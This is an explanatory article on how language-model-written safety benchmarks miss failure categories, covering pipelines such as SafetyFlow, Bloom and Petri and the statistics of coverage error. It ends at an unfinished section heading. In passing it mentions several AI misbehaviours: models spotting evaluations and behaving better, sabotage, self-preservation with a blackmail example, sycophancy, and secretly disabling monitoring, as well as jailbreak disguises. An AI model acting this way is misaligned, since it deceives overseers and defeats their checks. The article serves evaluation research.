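# Coverage gaps in safety benchmarks written by language models

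## How language models write safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how safely a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behaves. Testers send the model being tested, called the target, a set of prompts that each give it an opportunity to do harm, such as by explaining how to build a weapon or handing over a patient's records. The target's failure rate is the share of test cases in which it behaves unsafely. Because a benchmark can hold tens of thousands of prompts, testers often have a second language model, called the judge, grade the answers rather than grade them all by hand.

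People used to write the prompts for safety benchmarks. Now a language model, called the generator, often writes them, and sometimes it also draws up the list of dangers. One model can be generator, judge and target at once. Most benchmarks group their prompts into named categories of risk or behaviour, such as "privacy violations". Readers tend to compare results across model families, which are groups of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen.

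A benchmark can only test the situations its generator proposes. If a family of models gives dangerous advice when a parent asks how much medicine to give a child, but the generator never writes a prompt of that kind, the family's score will not reflect the failure. Coverage is the share of relevant failure situations that a benchmark tests, and a coverage gap is a set of relevant situations that it leaves untested. Relevance has to be defined by a stated list of situations or a distribution of real use, and a benchmark may cover nearly all of one list and very little of another. Often there is no stated list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they uncover.

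### Origins and spread

Safety benchmarks written by language models go back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Anthropic released an accompanying dataset of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as "wealth seeking inclination". People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowdworkers spot-checked.

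The dataset's human-written and model-written questions covered the same categories, and *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) later compared them directly. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions about power-seeking and 88% of the model-written ones. This was the largest difference, but the average over the 16 categories was still 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. A newer generator reduced the difference to 2 or 3 points, but only after the researchers extracted the topics of the human-written questions and told it to write about those. At least part of the difference therefore seems to have come from the questions' topics. A judge model from another family rated the human-written questions slightly lower for quality (7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written ones), so they were not necessarily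 better.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 102 released since the start of 2023, 21 (20.6%) consisted entirely of prompts or questions written by models, most often some version of GPT-3.5. The 2024 audit of the Anthropic questions estimated that 45% of the benchmarks in the same catalogue had at least some model-written items. Both figures are now old, and they aren't directly comparable because the first counts only datasets written entirely by models.

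Röttger and colleagues also found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 from 2023. Anything a language model left out of an early dataset can therefore also be missing from several later benchmarks. The method has since expanded beyond text, and *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) presents a pipeline for models that take both images and text.

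### Why developers automate

The plainest reason to use language models to write safety benchmarks is that it saves labor. BBQ, a hand-built test of social bias, took about two person-years of work, spread across eight people over six months, according to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). The company's own models could generate evaluations in minutes. Anthropic warned, however, that such tests may inherit the generator's biases and fabrications, which could skew results in ways that are hard to untangle.

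Benchmarks also saturate as they age, meaning that the best models score too close together for the benchmark to tell them apart. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports mean accuracy on widely used safety tests of at least 99% in one testing framework and 97.5% in another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks of all kinds. It divides the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard by the gap's standard error to get R, then computes a saturation index S = exp(−R²). An index of 0.7 or more, which means a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, counts as high saturation. By that measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

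The count of saturated benchmarks depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop huge test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute it as if a test of n items had only √n, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. With the full n, the order of the benchmarks hardly changes (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same saturation band. Keeping the test items secret did not appear to reduce saturation, although only four benchmarks in the sample were private. Fully model-written benchmarks showed low saturation, but they were also recent, and it is not yet clear whether their authorship or their age explains the result.

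The third reason is contamination. Benchmark items are on the public web, which is a source of training data, so a later model may have been trained on the test items. Single-use tests are the obvious solution, but writing each one by hand would cost far too much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a growing reliance on synthetic data to produce such tests.

### From source texts to a score

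*SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a single system meant to carry out the whole process of building a safety benchmark "without any human intervention". The system divides the work among seven agents, each a language model that writes and runs its own code and calls a few ready-made tools. In the main experiment, the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and produced a benchmark of 23,446 prompts in 93.95 hours.

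Every pipeline starts from either a seed (a description of the behaviour to test, with examples and settings) or a corpus of source texts. SafetyFlow starts from a corpus of two million harmful texts, of which 47.6% came from existing safety datasets, 30.9% from language models and 21.5% from websites, including Reddit. Nearly half the corpus therefore reflects earlier decisions about what to test. SafetyFlow's Ingestion agent cleans the texts, keeps only those in eight languages and drops any shorter than 24 characters.

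The Categorization agent handles the next step, which is to produce the categories. Zhu and colleagues first asked a language model to list every dimension of safety it could, then subdivide each one. The proposals changed from one attempt to the next and left parts of the field uncovered, so the team instead merged the category lists of three older benchmarks, SaladBench, AirBench and DoNotAnswer. The resulting tree has 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. One branch runs from "Human Rights" to "Privacy Violations" to "Location Data". Merging protects against omissions that vary between attempts, but it provides no obvious way to add a risk missing from all three lists. The tree also has overlaps, such as defamation, which appears in two places.

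The Generation agent then adds prompts to categories that have few, partly by calling an "uncensored" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. The Augmentation agent rewrites prompts in the voice of a teacher or a gambler, in an angry or a cheerful tone, and translates them into all eight languages. This adds variety, but only to prompts and categories that the system already has.

Two agents filter the prompts. The Deduplication agent turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats any two prompts with a similarity above 0.75 as duplicates. The Filtration agent tries the prompts on a random set of language models and discards any prompt that draws no harmful answer from any of the models. In a trial without the Filtration agent, 69,436 prompts remained, and the safest and least safe targets were only 12.68 percentage points apart, compared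 with 33.37 on the finished benchmark.

The seventh agent, Dynamic Evaluation, makes prompts harder during the test by adding context or disguising them with known jailbreaks, which are phrasings that get past a model's refusals.

The targets now answer. Zhu and colleagues ran 49 models and used GuardReasoner, a model built for the purpose, as the judge. It labels each answer harmful or not harmful. The final score is

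safety rate = 1 − (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₇) / 7,

where each h is the share of harmful answers in one dimension. All seven dimensions weigh the same, whatever their size. "Toxicity" has 7,552 prompts and "Child & Sexual" has 1,069, so a single answer in the smaller group moves the total about seven times as much. Among the 20 models in the main results, Claude-4-Sonnet came first with 95.31% and GLM-Z1-32B last with 61.94%. DeepSeek-V3 came tenth with 85.80%. It had also driven the agents that built the test, an overlap that invites the question of self-bias, the amount by which a model scores better on a test it wrote or graded than on an independent one.

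The phrase "without any human intervention" needs some qualification. Zhu and colleagues picked the sources, wrote each agent's task and tools, settled on the merged categories and chose the judge. They also set the duplicate threshold at 0.75, because the agent tended to choose 0.9 and keep too much. They give the chain's overall success rate as 60%, so presumably someone has to notice a failed run and restart it. But no human made the detailed choices that most of a benchmark's coverage depends on: the final wording and boundaries of the 265 subcategories, which prompts belonged in each, what the new prompts said, which prompts survived, and whether a given answer was harmful.

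The 2026 survey of 210 benchmarks found that 79% rely mainly or solely on the percentage of answers that meet a yes-or-no criterion. A single percentage can combine results that should be kept separate. Deniz and colleagues studied aiXamine, a public leaderboard whose safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two check whether its output contains harmful language. The researchers compared the leaderboard's ranking with a ranking on freshly generated prompts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. They found a τ of −0.016 for the nine-test average and 0.670 for the seven refusal tests alone.

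They take this to be a general property of averaged safety scores, but their evidence for that is thinner. On HELM Safety, a second leaderboard with ten models, the full average matched the new ranking slightly better (0.600) than the refusal tests alone did (0.511).

### Fixed sets and regenerated suites

SafetyFlow produces a fixed set of 23,446 prompts, and every user starts from that set until somebody builds a new version. SSP-Bench, by Deniz and colleagues, regenerates its suite on each run. The specification stays the same, but random choices change the subtopics and prompts. Its safety prompts draw on a database of real incidents involving AI. Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built at Anthropic, also writes new scenarios each time, and Anthropic asks users to cite its results together with the seed that produced them.

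Anyone can check what a fixed test set covers by reading through it, but the coverage of a regenerated suite depends on the process that generates it, and one run shows only a sample of what that process can produce. Deniz and colleagues ran their safety pipeline three times and got nearly the same ranking of models each time (a mean τ of about 0.93). This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on chance variation in a single run. It is little evidence about coverage, because a generator with the same instructions and the same source can leave out the same situations in all three runs.

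### Three faults that are not coverage gaps

Wrong labels are the most familiar fault. The 2024 audit found wrong answer keys and missing options in Anthropic's 2022 questions. Tests written by humans have similar errors. Anthropic found mislabelled and unanswerable items in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Such errors can raise or lower a score, and a reader can find them by checking the items one by one.

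Leaked items may have good questions and correct labels, but the model being tested saw them in training, so its answers reflect memory more than its usual behaviour. The natural remedy is to write new prompts.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. The target model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would with a real user. To counter this, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool that runs automated audits of models, added measures to make its scenarios more realistic.

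In all three cases, somebody can inspect a test case by checking its label, searching the training data for its text, or reading the target's reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. A coverage gap cannot be found this way, because the prompt that would have exposed the failure does not exist. The usual repairs do not fill the gap either. A team could correct every label, replace every prompt and make every scenario lifelike, and still have no question from a parent about a child's medicine.

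## How a missing category changes a safety score

Survey statisticians call this problem coverage error. A telephone poll of all adults can't reach people without a telephone, and if those people differ from everyone else, the poll gets the wrong answer. Unlike people who refuse to answer, they leave no record, because they were never on the pollster's list. The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic that also applies to a safety benchmark.

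### The size of the error

Take all the relevant situations, weighted by how often they occur, and let p be the share that the benchmark leaves untested. Call the model's failure rate R_in in the tested situations and R_out in the untested ones. The true failure rate, R, is the weighted average of the two:

R = (1 − p) × R_in + p × R_out.

The benchmark reports only R_in. Subtracting that from R gives the error:

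R − R_in = p × (R_out − R_in).

A positive result means the benchmark overstates the model's safety. The formula assumes that the tested situations are weighted correctly relative to one another.

The error in a benchmark's failure rate is the share of situations it omits multiplied by the difference between the model's failure rates in the omitted and tested situations, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine the error. A benchmark that omits half of all relevant situations still gives the correct failure rate if the model fails equally often in both halves. But one that omits 5% of them understates the failure rate by 4.9 percentage points if the model fails in 2% of the tested situations and all of the omitted ones.

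Usually nobody knows R_out, because nobody has tested those situations. But it must be between 0 and 100%, so R must be between (1 − p) × R_in and (1 − p) × R_in + p. If a fifth of situations are missing and the benchmark reports 2%, the true rate could be anything from 1.6% to 21.6%. Calculating this range requires p, which has to be estimated by separate methods.

### When the ranking reverses

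Suppose situations fall into five equally common categories. Family X fails 2% of the time in four of them and 30% of the time in the fifth, which might be questions about children's medicine. Family Y fails 5% of the time in each of the five. The generator never proposes the fifth category.

| | Family X | Family Y |
|---|---|---|
| Four tested categories (the reported score) | 2% | 5% |
| Missing category | 30% | 5% |
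| All five categories (the true rate) | 7.6% | 5% |

The benchmark ranks X as the safer family, but X actually fails about one and a half times as often as Y. The benchmark understates X's failure rate by 0.2 × (30 − 2) = 5.6 points. Its error for Y is zero because Y fails equally often in every category.

X does not need a failure rate as high as 30% for the ranking to be wrong. If it fails x% of the time in the missing category, its true rate is (4 × 2 + x)/5, which passes Y's 5% once x exceeds 17. For any two families where X looks safer, the order reverses when

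p × (X_out − Y_out) > (1 − p) × (Y_in − X_in).

The left side is X's disadvantage in the untested situations multiplied by their share of all situations, and the right side is X's advantage in the tested situations multiplied by their share. The rarer the missing category, the worse X has to do in it to fall behind Y. If the fifth category made up only 5% of situations, X would have to fail in more than 62% of them.

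A missing category doesn't affect rankings if including it would raise every family's failure rate by the same amount. Every score is then too low, but the order of the families and the distances between them are correct. The order is also correct if every family has the same failure rate in the missing category. If X and Y both failed there 30% of the time, their true rates would be 7.6% and 10%, so X would still be ahead, by 2.4 points instead of 3. The ranking may be wrong when the missing category includes a characteristic weakness, a kind of failure much more common in one model family than in others. How much real families differ in this way has to be measured.

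### Wrong weights

A benchmark can include a category and still give it too little weight; leaving the category out is the extreme case, where the weight is zero. Suppose 5% of the generator's prompts cover the fifth category, and the score is the percentage of failures. X now scores 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, and Y still scores 5%. The ranking remains wrong until the fifth category makes up about 11% of the prompts.

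A benchmark can have both faults. If B is the score it reports and R_in is the score it would have reported with the right weights, then

R − B = p × (R_out − R_in) + (R_in − B).

The two terms can have opposite signs, so a benchmark with a serious gap may be roughly right by luck.

The right weights are not obvious. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying each category's failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs in real conversations. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of prompts involving hate or toxicity. If every non-refusal counts as a failure, the failure rates are 2.2% and 4.9%, so the second is about twice the first. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the prevalence of self-harm was about 5 in 10,000 and that of hate about 14 in 10,000. After weighting, the figure for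 hate is about six times that for self-harm.

Weighting requests by frequency is reasonable if the aim is to predict how many failures users will encounter. It works less well when some failures matter far more than others, because a rare request for help with a biological weapon would get almost no weight. Any single score involves a choice about weighting. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark rewards permissive models if most of its requests are safe and cautious models if most are unsafe.

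Readers who disagree with a benchmark's weights can apply their own if its developers publish the results for each category. They cannot reweight a missing category, because it has no results.

### Why more prompts do not help

Suppose testers run 2,000 prompts from the four tested categories and family X fails 40 of them, which is 2%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000),

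or about 1.4% to 2.6%. The true rate of 7.6% is far outside it. With 20,000 prompts, the interval narrows to between 1.8% and 2.2%, which makes the wrong answer look even more certain. With just 50 prompts and one failure, the exact interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. That does include the true rate, but only because it is too wide to be of much use. Extra prompts reduce the error due to chance, and they have no effect on p × (R_out − R_in).

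Researchers can rarely measure this kind of error in large surveys, but during the COVID-19 pandemic they could check the answers against official vaccination records. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India from 2021. The larger one had a median sample of 25,000 people, not selected at random, and its estimates of vaccine uptake were off by an average of 37 percentage points. The smaller one, a designed survey with a median sample of 2,700, was off by 14. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that the benchmark vaccination rate fell outside the confidence intervals of 29 out of 34 surveys.

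Surveys are also less accurate when people refuse to answer or misreport their vaccinations, so these figures do not measure coverage error alone. They do show that an estimate from a bad sample can be wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow. The Indian researchers could discover the error because a national vaccination database existed, but there is no equivalent record of every situation in which a language model fails.

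### When a model never fails

When a model passes every prompt, testers can put an upper limit on its failure rate, though the rate may not be zero. A model that fails a fraction f of the time has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of passing n independent prompts in a row. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is approximately 3/n for samples of more than about 30, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,000 prompts without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.15%.

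Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero cases do not show that a drug is free of the effect, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients.

The rule has a similar limitation in a safety benchmark. In the derivation, f is the chance of failure on a prompt drawn from this particular test, so the rule limits R_in but does not limit R_out. If family X never failed in the four tested categories but failed 30% of the time in the fifth, the testers would report a rate below 0.15% after 2,000 prompts, although the true rate was 6%. If they knew that a fifth of situations were missing but not how X behaved in them, they could claim only that R is below 0.8 × 0.15% + 20%, or about 20.1%. Running a million more prompts would not bring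 that limit below 20%.

### How much a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change a reader's beliefs. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and Kaur's analysis covers both fixed benchmarks and more flexible attacks. The aim is partly to defend benchmarks against the view that they are close to worthless. The argument rests on these premises:

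1. A safety test supports an inference from behaviour in the test to behaviour in deployment, where real people use the model. The inference needs a large enough sample, test prompts that represent deployment, and good behaviour that extends beyond the exact wording of the test.
2. The tester is choosing between two hypotheses: the model has a dangerous failure rate f, or it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at f/2.
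3. The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio, Λ. This is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way.
4. The trials are approximately independent, and the rule for scoring answers does not change.
5. The tester has a limited budget. Kaur's example is 100,000 prompts.

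It follows that n prompts without a failure have a likelihood ratio of

Λ = [(1 − f) / (1 − f/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the dangerous rate is 1%, a clean run on AdvBench cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of about 14, which is substantial evidence. If the dangerous rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so the odds fall by only about 23%. With N prompts, a clean run cannot cut the odds by a factor of k if the dangerous rate is below approximately 2 × ln(k) / N. For example, a clean run on 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds if the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

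Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure also favours the acceptable hypothesis in this case, because the dangerous model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three times. At a dangerous rate of 0.1%, a single failure counts against the model and is 1.7 times as strong as a clean result.

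The assumption that prompts are independent is doubtful for many benchmarks, because models tend to pass or fail reworded versions of a prompt together. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,000 prompts provide about as much information as 590 independent ones. Kaur describes this as a rough approximation. Such correlation is a particular concern for pipelines that reword their own prompts, as SafetyFlow does.

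For coverage, the most important premise is that the test represents deployment. Kaur describes a hypothetical model that fails only in one group of situations, which the test almost never samples but which makes up nearly all of real use. The model will probably pass the test and then fail almost every time in deployment. Without an assumption that links the test to deployment, a clean result therefore places no upper limit on the deployment failure rate.

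A limit on p would be one such assumption. If testers could show that at most 2% of relevant situations were missing and that the others had the right weights, 2,000 prompts without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 2.1%. However, the 2% limit would be hard to justify.

Kaur looked for evidence about this link by comparing two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. But the messages came from ordinary use, and a benchmark of attacks may differ from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question. Differences in wording also don't measure how often a model fails, so they cannot provide a value for R_out.

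The same framework shows why the number of prompts is a poor measure of a test's worth. Kaur replaces the model's failure rates with the probabilities that a testing procedure finds a failure in a dangerous model and in an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful attempt to break the model is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts without a failure, where a failure rate of 0.1% counts as dangerous. If both are 90%, an unsuccessful attempt provides no evidence either way.

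If a benchmark has no questions about children's medicine, a model that is dangerous only on that subject is as likely to get a clean result as an otherwise identical model that is safe on it. The likelihood ratio Λ for distinguishing the two models is therefore exactly 1, however many prompts the benchmark has. One check for such a gap is to run the benchmark on a reference model known to have the problem and measure how often the problem is detected. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish the detection rate.

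The formulas are elementary, as Kaur says, and go back to a 1983 paper on the rule of three. The failure rates are assumptions because few estimates have been published for the most advanced models. The limits could also change if adaptive testing, in which each prompt depends on earlier answers, proved much more efficient than independent prompts at finding rare failures.

### When two failure rates are comparable

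*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when a difference between two attack success rates shows that one model is safer than another. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, for which an attack succeeds.

The researchers start from the premise that the rate on a test only estimates an underlying quantity. That quantity depends on which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack. Claiming that one model is safer than another means comparing their underlying quantities. The comparison is sound if those quantities are worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and if the tests measure them accurately, which they call measurement validity.

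One of their examples of incoherence is a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The testers allowed the weaker-looking method one response per goal, but allowed the other method 392 and counted a success if any of them worked. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 prompts from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without any special attack, they got a success rate of 83%.

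A measurement can fail because the test includes prompts that do not belong in it, which is the reverse of a coverage gap. In that set of 160 prompts, ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case and clearly would not in two, and they considered the other seven borderline.

It can also fail because of the judge. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

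TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for one model but 90% and 30% for the other, the reported rates will be 46% and 60%. Even the wording of the judge's instructions matters: *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that it could move DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate from 13.3% to 37.5%.

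Even if families X and Y received identical prompts and the same number of attempts, and a perfect judge scored their responses, the comparison would not support a claim about all five categories, because the prompts represent only four. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that using the same procedure for every model does not by itself make the results comparable. The testers could, however, keep their scores and narrow the claim to "X is safer than Y in these four categories", which is true and which the benchmark supports.

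The researchers are also wary of comparing one model's scores across categories. A model may fail more often on "adult content" than on crime because the adult-content prompts were harder. The comparison makes sense if the prompts in both categories reflect what users ask, but many developers choose prompts by fairly arbitrary rules. A high failure rate in one category is therefore weak evidence that the model is especially weak there until models from other families have answered the same prompts.

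## How the generator's choice of scenarios leaves failures out

Gaps in a benchmark's coverage begin when its generator leaves situations out of the first list of scenarios. Later stages can remove more, but they cannot restore those missing from that list.

Researchers have described four reasons generators leave failures out when choosing scenarios. Generators keep producing typical, widely discussed failures, and they stay close to the seed they start from. Their safety training makes them refuse some scenarios and soften others. They also cannot convincingly simulate some of the environments in which a target might fail. The evidence is most direct for seeds and thinnest for refusals.

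### How Bloom builds a test

Much of the evidence comes from Bloom, because Gupta and colleagues swapped different models into individual stages of the pipeline and measured what changed. Bloom tests one behaviour at a time. A researcher writes the seed, and four stages then run automatically:

1. Understanding: a model reads the seed and writes an account of the behaviour, how it arises and why it matters.
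2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the target's instructions, the tools it can use and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario with the target. It plays the user and makes up the output of any tools that the target calls. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole suite.

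The main result is the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues published results for 16 target models and four behaviours: delusional sycophancy (encouraging a user's delusions), sabotage under instruction during a long task, self-preservation, and self-preferential bias (favouring one's own work when asked to judge neutrally). They ran three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. As the evaluator at every stage, Claude Opus 4.1 interpreted the seeds, wrote the scenarios, played the users and tools, and graded the transcripts. If Opus 4.1 tends not to propose some kind of situation, that situation is likely to be missing from the tests of all 16 targets.

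### Typical failures come first

Language models repeat themselves when asked for ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models. They turned the responses into vectors and measured how similar they were, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8.

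Different models also produced similar outputs, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. If this also happens when models write safety tests, a second generator from another family will add fewer new scenarios than developers might expect. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn about combining models to get diverse output.

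The size of this effect is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same question are bound to be somewhat alike. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief may share a topic, a length and a tone. Pairs like this, with different ideas, had a typical similarity of about 0.7. *Artificial Hivemind* had compared its results with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1. Its current text describes that comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

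With the stricter comparison, 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs of responses to the same request. The repetition therefore seems real but smaller than it first appeared. Nobody knows how it compares with human repetition on the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

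Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, while the 23 rarest comparisons together appeared in 6%. A benchmark generator may similarly be able to write an unusual scenario but hardly ever do so. If a kind of scenario makes up one in a thousand of its proposals, there is about a 90% chance that a suite of 100 will not include it.

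Most of this research is about metaphors, stories and word lists. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), for example, asked six models to name words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in each of the Llama, Phi and Qwen families.

Some evidence comes from work closer to software testing. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) compared students with language models at writing user stories, short statements of what someone needs from software. The models covered the basic requirements well, but the students' stories were far more diverse than any model's. A safety benchmark with the same pattern would include the obvious dangers and miss many of the unusual ones.

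The closest evidence on safety tests comes from *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes a system that writes attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). The system combines nine categories of risk with twelve attack strategies, giving 108 pairings. The paper reports that an unguided generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings and repeat similar scenarios, so the system steers it towards neglected pairings. This should spread the tests more evenly, but the tests still cover only the nine categories of risk.

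#### Why training narrows the output

A likely cause is preference training, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of which responses are better. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people tend to prefer familiar text (a "typicality bias"), so the training rewards typical answers.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises research that traced the loss of diversity to preference training. An earlier step, in which models learn from examples of good answers, had preserved it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, drew responses that all had essentially the same meaning. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a related estimate that the number of plausible next steps as a model writes falls from about 12 before such training to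 about 1.2 after it.

These findings suggest that models trained most heavily to be helpful and safe may be poor at proposing unusual failures. A direct test would need to compare the safety scenarios a model writes before and after preference training, and no experiment cited here does that.

#### Whether asking for variety helps

Telling the generator to be original may do little to increase the number of different ideas it produces. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for metaphors, and the most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, one measure of the response vectors' spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of different ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the classifiable responses did, however, fall from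 48% to about 35%.

The diversity of a benchmark's vectors can be a misleading measure of its coverage, because a generator could get a much better diversity score by writing about the same few dangers in more varied language. Diversity scores are also often unavailable. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) examined six methods of generating data for AI agents and found that only one explicitly reported any measure of diversity.

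Asking for a list may work better than asking the same question repeatedly. Of the 37 comparisons in the metaphors for time, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a similar method, in which the model gives several possible answers with a probability for each, and the user picks among them at random. Such methods make better use of the ideas a model already has, but they still leave out any danger that the model doesn't list.

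### What the seed leaves out

Petri, another tool from Anthropic, explores more freely than Bloom, though this does not necessarily solve the problem. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as a request to test whether a model will secretly disable its own monitoring. An auditor model then improvises a conversation with the target, and can rewind it to try another approach. A judge scores the transcript on 36 standard dimensions. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure how common they are.

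Petri depends heavily on its seed scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the models of the time were not particularly good at inventing scenarios from scratch, but were better at varying ones that somebody had already written. Newer models may have improved, but people still did much of the inventing for the published version. The first release had 111 seeds, and Petri 2.0 added 70 more. Anthropic said its researchers develop seeds by brainstorming, reading about real incidents and talking to colleagues.

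Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly produce each behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but the comparison still covers only the situations those seeds lead to.

Bloom's published tests start from even narrower material. The self-preservation seed included one example transcript, in which a model resorted to blackmail, and the sabotage seed included two, both from a test called SHADE-Arena. Bloom's standard instructions tell the generator to be creative and not to fixate on the examples, but the examples can still change what it writes.

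#### An experiment with political questions

Gupta and colleagues measured these changes directly. They gave Opus 4.1 a definition of political bias and asked it for 100 scenarios, each with a single question. A separate model classified the questions by type, topic and political charge. The researchers then changed one setting at a time and ran each version three times.

Adding two example questions, one from each side of American politics, made the new questions more charged in both directions. When the researchers gave the generator web search and pointed it to the two main parties' websites, it wrote mostly neutral policy questions. The effect of reasoning is less clear, because the main text says that reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but the appendix reports that turning extended reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

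The test questions also varied by generator. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that asked for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 tended to write questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a strong Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote the most with a conservative slant.

Suppose a target gives biased answers only when the user's question is partisan. It could look neutral in a test written by GPT-5 and biased in one written by Grok 4. A developer could reduce this problem by combining questions from several generators. But none of the configurations produced many questions that the classifier labelled as cultural, so even a test that combined all of them would underrepresent cultural questions.

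The experiment covered only one subject, and the researchers analysed the questions without measuring how each set would change a target's score. It is good evidence that the generator and the seed affect coverage, but does not establish how much they affect failure rates.

#### Gaps inside a category

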